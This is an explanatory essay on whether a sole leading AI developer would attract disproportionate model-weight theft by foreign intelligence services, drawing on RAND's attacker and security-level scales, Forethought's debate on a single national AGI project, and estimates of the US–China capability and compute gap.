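# Does a sole frontier AI leader draw disproportionate attack from foreign intelligence services?

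## Model weights, sole leaders and state intruders

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the limit of what AI can do. A developer's most valuable possession is its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without the developer, which makes them an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. It is much less clear how hard those services would try against any one company. A developer that alone held the most capable model might become the first target of every capable service abroad, and its security would then have to keep up with the additional attacks its success had attracted. Where several developers are nearly level, a thief can choose among them, and the loss of one model may matter less.

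### What a thief can take

A frontier model's weights are the product of large amounts of computing power, data and research skill. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training begins, though RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves.

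An intruder needs only one copy of the weights, because it works exactly as the original does. The developer keeps its own copy and may not know that another exists. It cannot log what people ask the stolen model, refuse dangerous requests or withdraw the model from use. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which helps the defender because that much data is harder to move unnoticed than a document.

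Foreign intelligence services can also steal the methods used to build models, from documents or from people who know them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways of training a model, refining it afterwards and running it more cheaply. Algorithmic progress halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights give a state a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the state trains from then on, provided it has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also harder to guard. A company can confine weights to a few servers, but an insight may sit in code, in slides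 and in the memory of dozens of researchers, and a short conversation can be enough to pass it on. The experts consulted for the study accordingly put human sources at the top of their list of threats. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires part of the stronger model's ability, and it doesn't require a break-in. The distiller sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains their own model on the answers, which produces an imitation of the stronger model. RAND lists distillation separately from copying the weight files among the ways an attacker could get at what the weights contain.

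Unauthorised use of a running model is a smaller loss still. An intruder with a stolen password or a false identity can query a model on the developer's own machines, but he cannot take a copy, and the developer can watch him and shut him out. RAND's study did not cover misuse of such legitimate channels. The difference between using a model and stealing it matters most where a developer restricts some of the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. Fable, open to all customers, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology; organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. An impostor admitted to the Mythos programme could use the less restricted model until somebody noticed, whereas a thief with the weights could keep using it indefinitely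 and could try to remove any remaining restraints.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Attackers have very different resources, and a defence that stops a criminal gang may not delay an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the scales unchanged. The staff and budget figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

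| Attacker class | People | Duration | Budget | Matching level, with examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 | SL1: standard commercial security products, access control |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy openings | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights on servers only, industry best practice throughout |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million | SL3: access only through interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of security |
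| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 | a year | $10 million | SL4: limits on data output built into hardware; four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | SL5: weights on a fully isolated network except in production use; eight independent layers |

Insiders fit the table badly. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but he already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND grouped the two together because defending against either costs about the same.

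The question depends mainly on OC5, which RAND describes as an operation comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a total budget of up to $1 billion for that operation alone. The staff include specialists in cybersecurity, the recruitment of human sources and physical operations, and their expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. They also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and powers that no private attacker has, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

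Priority is part of the definition of OC5. RAND treats the title of each class as illustrative and the text under it as binding, and the OC5 text limits the class to the "handful of operations" that the most capable states rank highest, so very few targets ever face one. Because the scale classifies operations rather than intelligence services, one service can appear in two classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. According to a press account it cites, American agencies conducted 231 cyber operations in 2011.

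A developer therefore cannot work out the security it needs from a list of its enemies. It may be certain that a particular state wants its weights and still not know whether to build for SL4 or SL5, because that depends on where the weights rank among everything else the state would like to steal. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described SL5 as the situation of being the priority target of a national cyber effort. A developer could also move up a foreign service's list of targets without improving its model, if rivals with comparable models fell behind.

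"Prize" means what a successful theft is worth to the state that commits it. "Attack effort" means the money, people, time, rare software exploits and human sources that the state devotes to one target. The state cannot use its exploits and human sources everywhere at once. RAND's scale measures effort but has no rule for deriving it from the prize, and RAND leaves others to decide which developers need which level.

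The attacker classes are thresholds on a continuum, and the specialists agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. An SL4 system should "likely" stop most operations of its corresponding class, but someone could only "plausibly" claim the same for an SL5 system. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system, though the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out requirements under that name.

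### Being first, being alone and being a state project

A sole leader is a developer whose best model is clearly more capable than every other developer's, at home and abroad. Near-peer labs are developers whose best models are close enough in capability that stealing any of them would be about equally useful. The leader's lead is the time another party would need to reach the same capability through its own work.

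Some company is nearly always the most capable, if only by a point on a benchmark, so knowing which one is first gives a foreign intelligence service little help in choosing a target. Being a sole leader is a stronger condition, because no other company has models capable enough to be an adequate substitute. Rivals in the same country count. Since 2023 every model at the frontier has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but an American company with an equally capable American rival is not a sole leader, however far both are ahead of China.

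A single government-backed project is defined by who organises and pays for the work, not by whether it leads. A private company could be the sole leader without government backing, and two rival states could each run a national project and be equally advanced. A state project may also have protection that a company cannot buy, since RAND expects that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community. Evidence from state projects therefore needs care when applied to private leaders, because the two may differ both in how much they attract spies and in how well they can keep them out.

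### Where the leading developers stand

At the end of November 2026 the leading American developers are near-peers, with three of them within five points of each other on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent comparison of models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its score of 65 put it in first place, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place eight days later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, which works out at about 62.

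Other measures also show a crowded frontier, but they rank the models differently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those models as the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but finds it poor at software engineering.

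First place has also become hard to keep. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to the middle of 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

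That count tracks models rather than developers, so it includes times when a company replaced its own best model, which would not set back a spy already inside the company. The environmental organisation Globaia, working from Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one developer to another. If the two counts rest on the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were a company overtaking its own model, and developers have held the lead for longer than seven weeks at a time. Even so, an OC5 operation takes years, and a service that began one today against the leading company could not count on that company still leading when the operation succeeded.

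The rankings also average over many skills and cover only models that outsiders can test, whereas an intelligence service may want one particular skill or an unreleased model. OpenAI, for example, restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Companies with similar scores on a general index could be far apart in a specialized field such as cybersecurity, and a foreign service choosing its target would care more about that gap than about a three-point difference in the average.

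## The view that a sole leader draws the heaviest attacks

The leading AI developers are still nearly level, so the claim that a sole leader would face the heaviest attacks is a forecast. The fullest argument for it concerns a related case, a single national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if the United States merged its leading AI developers or closed all but the best of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. "Western" in the title effectively means "American", because Davidson and Hadshar assume that no plausible AGI developer exists outside the United States and China.

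Davidson and Hadshar present the note as rough and tentative. They lean against centralising AI development in a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they leave open whether it would make model weights easier or harder to steal. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, though a large enough staff might still give attackers more ways in. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. But rivals would want its weights more, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single project "might motivate more serious attacks, which are harder to defend against", and that the attacks might come earlier.

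### Why one target would get the best teams

The note gives little explanation of why the motive would grow, as a reader complained in the comments on its forum version. A state that is behind in AI and thinks AI matters to its security can try to catch up through its own research, hold the leader back, or steal from the leader. Forethought gives a blockade of Taiwan as an example of holding the leader back. Theft is far less drastic than a blockade and quicker than research. According to the essay *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, the winner of a race to AGI would not keep its lead for long if its weights were easy to steal, because the loser would take them.

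If only one organisation has a model good enough to close the gap, an intelligence service that fails to break in can't steal an equivalent model from a more careless company. It has to try again with more people or better tools, or accept that its country will stay behind. The second-best developer's weights might help, but the leader would still be ahead.

A service also has to decide where to use its rarest tools. A secret software flaw may become useless once a victim discovers the intrusion, and a recruited employee can usually report on only one employer. If several targets are equally good, the service can save its best exploits and try more common methods on all of them. It has less reason to save them when one company has everything it wants, and its attack then comes closer to OC5, RAND's top class. How much more effort a service puts into a more valuable target is a separate question.

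The forum commenter calebp99 objected that it made more sense to ask what an attack would cost and how much harm it would do than when it would happen. A model stolen early would be weaker, and the theft would do little damage unless the model was dangerous in itself or could automate AI research. Davidson and Hadshar's side conceded that an early theft might matter less, but worried that China would get serious about stealing the weights sooner. That would leave less time to build strong security, which might not be ready before the models became dangerous. An intruder who gets in while the models are weak may also still be inside when better ones arrive.

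### Several targets instead of one

The same reasoning predicts lighter attacks on each company when several labs are near peers. One theft brings the thief level with all of them, and a second adds little. The thief can choose the easiest company to rob, so each company mainly needs better security than the others. An OC5 operation against one company would be wasteful if a smaller operation against another would produce an equivalent model.

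This protects careful companies more than careless ones. The state still wants the capability, and it will look for the company with the weakest defences. Another commenter on the note used invented numbers to argue that several projects would be less secure overall than one. If a thief had a 50% chance of robbing a single project, and the same chance against each of three companies with independent defences, it would succeed against at least one of the three about 88% of the time. The commenter then lowered the chance to 33% per company, because the thief would have to split its resources and might care less about the weights, but the thief's overall chance was still 70%. The chance per company would have to fall to about 21% before the three together were as safe as the single project.

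In this example, each company is safer than the single project would be, but the country is more likely to lose a frontier model. A sole leader could therefore be right to expect heavier attacks even if its country were better off with one leader than with three. The result also depends on how independent the three companies' defences are. Companies that share software or a cloud supplier may be breached together, which lowers the chance that at least one is breached but lets the thief take several models at once.

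A different commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that the projects only need to be secure enough, and that the American government could probably bring two to five of them up to SL4, perhaps even SL5. If it did, a foreign intelligence service would have no weakly defended company left to rob and would need a major operation whichever one it picked. Near-peers would then lose much of the protection they get from one another's weak security.

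### What a national project would tell its rivals

Some critics argue that the effort to steal a model depends on its capability, whoever owns it. Davidson and Hadshar answered that a national project would also send a signal. One of them wrote that if the American government pooled the country's resources to build AGI as soon as possible, that alone would make China "try much harder to steal the weights" than if private companies had reached the same capabilities. The other wrote that China might conclude that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States intends to dominate.

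The argument is that a rival government unsure how much AI matters will think it more valuable after seeing another government, with its own experts and secret assessments, commit a large part of its resources to it. This can happen even though the model itself has not changed. If the rival also expects the United States to use AGI against it, it has a reason to attack before the project has produced anything.

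The critic who had raised the capability objection found this plausible but doubted that "incentive" was the right word, because neither reason seemed to appeal to China's rational self-interest. Davidson and Hadshar changed the word to "motivation". They may have conceded too much, because a state can rationally treat a well-informed rival's heavy spending on something as evidence of its value. The critic also said that the government might centralise AI development to make it safe. Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed that this would make a difference, but thought a project to beat China much more likely.

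Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors similarly warn that a "Manhattan Project for AGI" "risks prompting hostile countermeasures", as quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025). They expect rivals to try to prevent a lasting imbalance, which rivals could do without stealing anything, for example through sabotage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a project.

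A private company's lead is a much weaker signal of what the American government believes. The company's spending has an obvious commercial explanation, and foreign specialists can learn what its released models can do by testing them. The signal gets stronger as the government becomes more involved. Military contracts, official limits on who may use a model and help from the security services would all suggest that officials regard the weights as a national asset. SL5 probably depends on that kind of help, so a private leader may be unable to get the best protection without revealing some of the government's interest.

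Without the signal that a national project would send, the case that a private leader attracts extra attacks rests mostly on the lack of a substitute target. When the critic pressed them, Davidson and Hadshar instead cited that signal and a national project's greater resources, which would produce a more capable model. Their argument therefore supports the view about state projects more than the view about private companies.

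### Keeping out everyone except China

Davidson and Hadshar also conclude from the two opposing effects that centralisation is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China. If one project is harder to steal from, fewer groups will be able to take its weights, and dangerous capabilities will spread less widely. But China is among the most capable thieves and has an unusually strong motive because it is racing the United States.

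On RAND's scale, a project that raised its security from SL3 to SL4 would probably stop most OC4 operations and nearly all weaker attackers. China could respond by making the project a top priority and mounting an OC5 operation instead. A criminal gang or a small state doesn't have the resources to do this. The improvement could therefore shut out weaker thieves while leaving China's chances roughly unchanged.

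This conclusion puzzled calebp99, who argued that better security also makes theft harder for China and should make it less inclined to try. Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed that this would be true if nothing else changed. But they argued that the added difficulty would discourage China less than other thieves, because China is more competent and wants the weights more. They added that centralisation could intensify the race and make China less likely to reach AGI first on its own, which would make theft more attractive.

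China's competence and existing motive are enough to conclude that better security would deter China less than weaker thieves, but not that China would try harder than before. China would try harder only if the race intensified, which is the least certain part of the reply. Forethought is unsure whether a merged project would pull further ahead. It would have more computing power in one place, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition might slow it down, and China might speed up in response.

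### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in Situational Awareness, his 2024 series of essays, that once rival governments "wake up to AGI", AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He expected an effort beyond even RAND's OC5, with China devoting billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating American AGI efforts, and perhaps using special operations teams.

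Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to be far ahead together, and he describes a threat to the leading labs as a group rather than to a sole leader. He expected attacks to intensify as foreign governments understand what AGI is worth and the labs get close to building it. Even after GPT-4 had led for a long time, he thought stealing its weights would do little for China without the methods used to build it, so he apparently did not think a long lead made a model especially valuable to steal. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* also describes a broad threat, in which malicious or irresponsible groups would probably target AGI developers, their suppliers and supporting organisations to gain a competitive advantage.

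A lab with several rivals may still be a target for foreign spies. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had fully penetrated every American AI lab and was downloading their research and code each night. *America's Superintelligence Project* says China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Even if both are right, a sole leader could attract heavier attacks than any lab faces now. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run enough OC4 operations to target every major AI company without making any of them a top priority.

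In the *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge under government direction, partly because a start-up could not withstand an all-out espionage campaign. Davidson and Hadshar fear the reverse, that the merger would help provoke such a campaign. If both are right, a merger meant to protect the weights would also increase the attacks on them.

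## The view that capability, not uniqueness, sets the effort

If merging AI companies into one project would both protect the weights and provoke attacks on them, which effect is larger depends partly on when the two arrangements are compared. A commenter on Forethought's note objected that Davidson and Hadshar had in effect compared them on the same date, when the centralised project would have a better model than the separate ones. The commenter wrote that most of the risks they discussed depend much more on how capable the AI is than on the date, so it would be fairer to compare the arrangements when each reaches the same level of capability. By that comparison, the incentive to steal the weights would be the same in both cases, and theft would be less likely from the centralised project because it would guard them better.

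On this view, being the sole leader does not draw extra attacks, because a foreign state wants what the model can do just as much when three companies have such a model as when one does.

### Fixing the date or fixing the capability

Suppose three separate companies would each reach some dangerous capability in December, and a merged project with all their computers would reach it in June. In June, a thief would gain more by robbing the merged project, because the separate companies would have had only weaker models. If we instead compare them at the same capability, the merged project in June and the companies in December, the thief would get an equally capable model either way, so the better-guarded holder is safer. The commenter would count the six-month difference separately, as an effect of reaching powerful AI sooner.

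This is the better way to judge how much harm a theft would do. But the incentive to steal would differ between June and December, because the thief's own progress would have changed. If China were on course to reach the capability by itself the following June, stealing the model from the merged project in June would save it a year, whereas stealing it from one of the companies in December would save six months. The difference would shrink if China sped up its own work in response to the merger, which Forethought thinks it might.

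The merged project would also have had six months less to build its defences, and those defences might not be better. In the comments on Forethought's note, calebp99 argued that one project has less to protect than several with the same total resources, because its engineers need to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that the resources might grow. In their example, three labs with 100 employees each are replaced by one project with 1,000, which would give a foreign service many more people to try to recruit.

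All of this assumes that centralisation speeds up development. The commenter guessed that it would, but another reader pointed out that a single project could stop to investigate warning signs. If the merged project were slower than the companies, both comparisons would favour it, so the choice between them would not matter. It would have a weaker model on any given date, and by the time it reached the dangerous capability, China would be closer behind and the project's defenders would have had longer to prepare.

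### What a rival believes

Comparing projects with equally capable models excludes the extra attacks that a better model would attract, but not those that Davidson and Hadshar expect from the signal a national project sends. The two causes are hard to tell apart in practice because the same spending builds the model and sends the signal.

The commenter thought the signal could work if China responds more to "social proof" that AI matters than to the AI capabilities it can observe, or if it wants to compete for the sake of competing. In the commenter's terms, either would be a motivation rather than an incentive.

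A government spends on espionage according to what it believes a secret is worth, so the choice of word makes little difference to how heavy the attacks will be. It matters more for working out what could reduce them. A developer can't make its model less valuable to a thief without making it worse, but the US government can influence what foreign governments believe about American intentions.

The commenter's example, a project founded for safety, would make China less inclined to think that the United States is trying to dominate, if China took the stated purpose seriously. It would probably still persuade China that AGI matters, since a government is unlikely to take over an industry because of a minor hazard. Such a project might therefore provoke China less than one built to beat China, but still attract more attacks than private companies with equally good models.

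Signals also matter more when a model is unreleased, because foreign specialists can't openly test it. The way officials treat its developer may then be some of the best evidence available of its capability.

The commenter's objection defeats the simplest version of the claim, since a capability doesn't become more useful to steal just because only one project has it. A state could still try harder to steal it if it were further behind or its government became more alarmed. The objection also covers only how much a state wants a capability, not which company it will target. If three companies have equivalent models, the state may want the capability just as much but have less need to break into any particular company.

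### Robbing any of the leading labs

A stronger version of the view starts from the thief's position. A state that trails every leading lab gains from stealing a model from any of them, and small differences among the labs hardly affect the gain. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the frontier on average. If the second-best American lab is a month behind the best, stealing its model would still save China about six months. Having a near-peer therefore does little to make either lab a less valuable target.

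The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, made a similar case about American developers as a group. It put China seven to ten months behind and argued that the most attractive targets would be internal models, which companies are still testing or have built for their own research. China could use them to strengthen its military and cyber operations and speed up its own AI research.

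According to the article, these internal models will become more attractive as China closes the gap. A state that has nearly matched the released models has less to gain from stealing them, and can only get further ahead by taking something newer. Internal models also make it harder to tell which labs are near-peers. Two companies with similar public products may be months apart in their unreleased work, and a foreign service that has infiltrated both may know this when the public does not.

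An intelligence service has several reasons to attack all the leading labs at once. Any one operation may fail, and the lab that leads today may not lead when an operation succeeds. The labs also have different methods, so a second theft could add something even if the second set of weights did not. Some of the work of attacking one lab can also be reused against the others, because a flaw in software they all use can give access to each of them.

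These are good reasons to spy on every leading lab, but a state may not be able to mount top-priority operations against all of them. RAND's OC5 class covers only a handful of operations by the most capable states. Three or four AI labs might be included, though they would displace other intelligence targets, but a dozen would be too many. A service could instead mount smaller operations against all the labs and commit its best people and tools wherever it found a promising way in.

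### The case that every frontier lab is already a top target

Some security specialists think the leading companies should all prepare for the heaviest attacks. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish said it was realistic to expect the most capable states to "heavily prioritize and target the top AI companies". Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and previously worked on security at Anthropic. He concluded that the top companies needed SL5, though he thought SL4 might be enough for a company ranked, say, 400th on China's list of targets.

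He based this partly on what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands, including helping to develop weapons, and partly on what states had already stolen. Chinese hackers broke into less secure companies working on the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, and worked outwards from there to take many of the designs. They also stole 22 million personnel records from the American government.

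These cases show that a determined state can take things another government badly wants to protect. They are weaker evidence about targets with near-peers, because there was only one F-35 programme and one such collection of American personnel files, and the state could not steal an equivalent elsewhere. The choice of less secure contractors even fits the rival view that a thief with several possible victims picks the easiest.

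Ladish also thought that the most capable states could break into almost any target, but that doing so was expensive enough to make them choose carefully. Replacing a secret software flaw that a victim has discovered, for example, can cost millions of dollars. If states have to choose, they may give near-peers lower priority than they would give a sole leader.

How much effort a state puts into an attack also depends on how well the target defends itself. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most labs had reached only SL2 to SL3, and expected states had already stolen model weights or other important intellectual property. If he was right, a standard OC4 operation could have been enough, and a service would have had no reason to spend a hundred times as much on an OC5 operation. A lab can therefore be among the most valuable targets without facing an OC5 operation. If all the leading labs reached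 SL4, a state that still wanted their models would have to make at least one of them a top priority.

So it is plausible that every near-peer lab is valuable enough to be a top target, but the claim that foreign intelligence services already put that much effort into attacking each one is still a forecast. Aschenbrenner's prediction of an all-out campaign against the leading labs is open to the same doubt, since he expected it once foreign governments understood what AGI was worth.

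### Where the two views still disagree

Under both views, attacks should increase when one developer's model becomes more capable than everyone else's. Their predictions differ when the number of developers with a model that capable changes but the model itself does not.

| What changes | If capability sets the effort | If being alone adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's model improves and its rivals' models do not | More attacks on the leader | More attacks on the leader, for two reasons |
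| The leader's model stays the same and its rivals drop out | No change for the leader | More attacks on the leader |
| A rival draws level with the leader | No change for the leader, more attacks on the rival | Fewer attacks on the leader |
| A government merges the labs without producing a better model | No change, unless foreign governments read it as a signal | More attacks on the merged project than on any one lab before |

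The second row comes closest to a clean test, but even there the views could be hard to tell apart. If a service had teams targeting three labs and two of the labs dropped out, it might move the freed teams to the third. That lab would then face more attacks even though its model was no more valuable than before.

The value of a stolen model is disputed. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to one, because it lacks the computers and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He says a model that was not already public and was among the best for its price might be an exception. The value to a state is therefore mainly strategic, and depends on how much the copy would advance the state's own capabilities. *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that losing a race to AGI is worse for a state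 that cannot steal the winner's weights. Strong security at every lab would then make a single successful theft more valuable.

It is also unclear how attack effort responds to a model's value. Effort might rise steadily with value, or jump when a government decides that AI is a top priority. If it jumps, several near-peer labs could become top priorities at the same time, and a sole leader might attract little more effort than each of them. If it rises steadily, the extra months a thief would gain by stealing from a leader well ahead of everyone else would matter more.

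The historical record is of limited help in settling this because it is incomplete. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets in leaked records of the US National Security Agency had never been publicly identified as victims. A count of known intrusions is therefore weak evidence of how a service ranks its targets, and a lab with no reported breaches may have been breached without noticing.

The last dispute is whether a leader's security can keep up. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and warned that a company paying for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. A sole leader has more room to spend the money because no competitor is close enough to overtake it quickly. Being alone may therefore help a leader pay for its defence, even if it also brings heavier attacks, but SL5 might still require years of research however much the leader spends.

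## What a stolen model is worth to a state

Stealing a model can benefit a state in two ways. It closes the gap between the state's best existing model and the stolen one, and it may give the state a capability that few others have, until others develop it too. Only the second benefit depends on there being a sole leader, because the state has the same gap to close when two or three labs share the lead.

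### One leader or three

Three hypothetical cases show the difference. In case A, one lab is six months ahead of both its domestic rivals and the thief. In case B, three labs in the same country are each six months ahead of the thief. In case C, one lab is twelve months ahead of everyone else.

| Case | Ground the thief gains | Holders after the theft | Time before anyone else arrives unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
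| A: one lab, six months ahead | six months | two | six months |
| B: three labs, six months ahead | six months | four | none, since others are already there |
| C: one lab, twelve months ahead | twelve months | two | twelve months |

A theft in case B advances the thief as far as one in case A, but three companies already have the stolen capability. A theft in case C is worth the most, because it advances the thief twice as far and the thief shares the capability with only one other holder for a year.

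The value of catching up may also rise faster than the lead. In case A, the copy starts six months ahead of the thief's own models and steadily loses that advantage over six months, as the thief's own labs catch up. In case C, the copy starts twelve months ahead and takes a year to lose its advantage. The advantage is twice as large and lasts twice as long, so the total is four times as great (½ × 12 × 12 = 72, against ½ × 6 × 6 = 18). This sum counts every month of advantage as equally useful, which won't be true for a state that already has a model good enough for its purposes.

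The value of exclusivity is harder to estimate because it depends on whom the thief is competing with. The Chinese government may see three American labs as one opponent. However many American companies have the capability, the United States has it before the theft and both countries have it afterwards, so the number of companies makes little difference to the balance between the two. The number matters more to the thief's position against other countries. Three labs have more customers and employees than one, which gives other countries more chances to buy or copy the capability. After a theft from a sole leader, the thief has something that almost no third country can get. For a state concerned mainly with the United States, a sole leader's exclusivity therefore adds less value than the number of holders suggests.

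Case B is closest to the present situation. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies.

### How far ahead the American labs are

Most published estimates of the gap between countries look backwards, measuring how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. A state considering theft needs to know how long it would take to reach today's frontier without stealing, and the backward-looking estimates are only a proxy for that. The blogger scaling01 distinguishes the two measures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and points out that the forward-looking gap is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up the work.

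On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI gives a longer average lag for Chinese models, open and closed together, of seven months since 2023, with individual gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

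The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cyber ability alone. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Anthropic's February 2026 model, Opus 4.6, on short tasks that test single skills, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated attacks against whole networks.

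Independent tests can show a much larger gap than a developer's own. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which a developer cannot train for. *How far behind are open models?* likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. These findings are a reason to be wary of the narrowest estimates, such as the 6% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence found after GLM-5.2 came out (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). A percentage gap also can't be converted directly into months.

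Later estimates put China six to nine months behind. The non-profit 80,000 Hours gives six and a half, based on dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from six or seven and adds about two, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months are the author's personal estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. A theft today might therefore advance China by about half a year if it took a released model, and by somewhat more if it took an internal one.

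### Too few computers

A thief needs computers to run a stolen model, and Chinese developers have far fewer than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports, from Epoch's own data on AI companies, that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI's advantage was even greater. But MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and the comparison leaves out much larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a broader estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. That figure includes the computers Chinese companies rent abroad.

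The shortage of computing power limits what a state can do with a stolen model more than whether it can use one. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a cyber unit or a weapons laboratory could probably manage with a modest number of servers. Supplying a whole economy, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, would take much more. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies rent most of their foreign computing power, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. These rented computers may be of little use for running a stolen model, because a state would take a serious risk by putting the weights on machines that foreign companies own.

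Computing power also affects how long the thief stays level. The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation has let Chinese labs recover about half of it. Because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, 80,000 Hours compares the help from distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. On this estimate, each fourfold difference in computing power is worth about six and a half months, half the lead from a sixteenfold difference. Stealing a model would bring China level on the day of the theft but add no chips, so the old gap would open up again unless the copy also improved China's own research.

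### What the weights leave out

A state that steals only a model's weights gets that one model and learns little, beyond its architecture, about how to build the next one. It would also need the developer's methods to do that.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which refines a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made its own language models far more usable, even though it would not have gained a working model.

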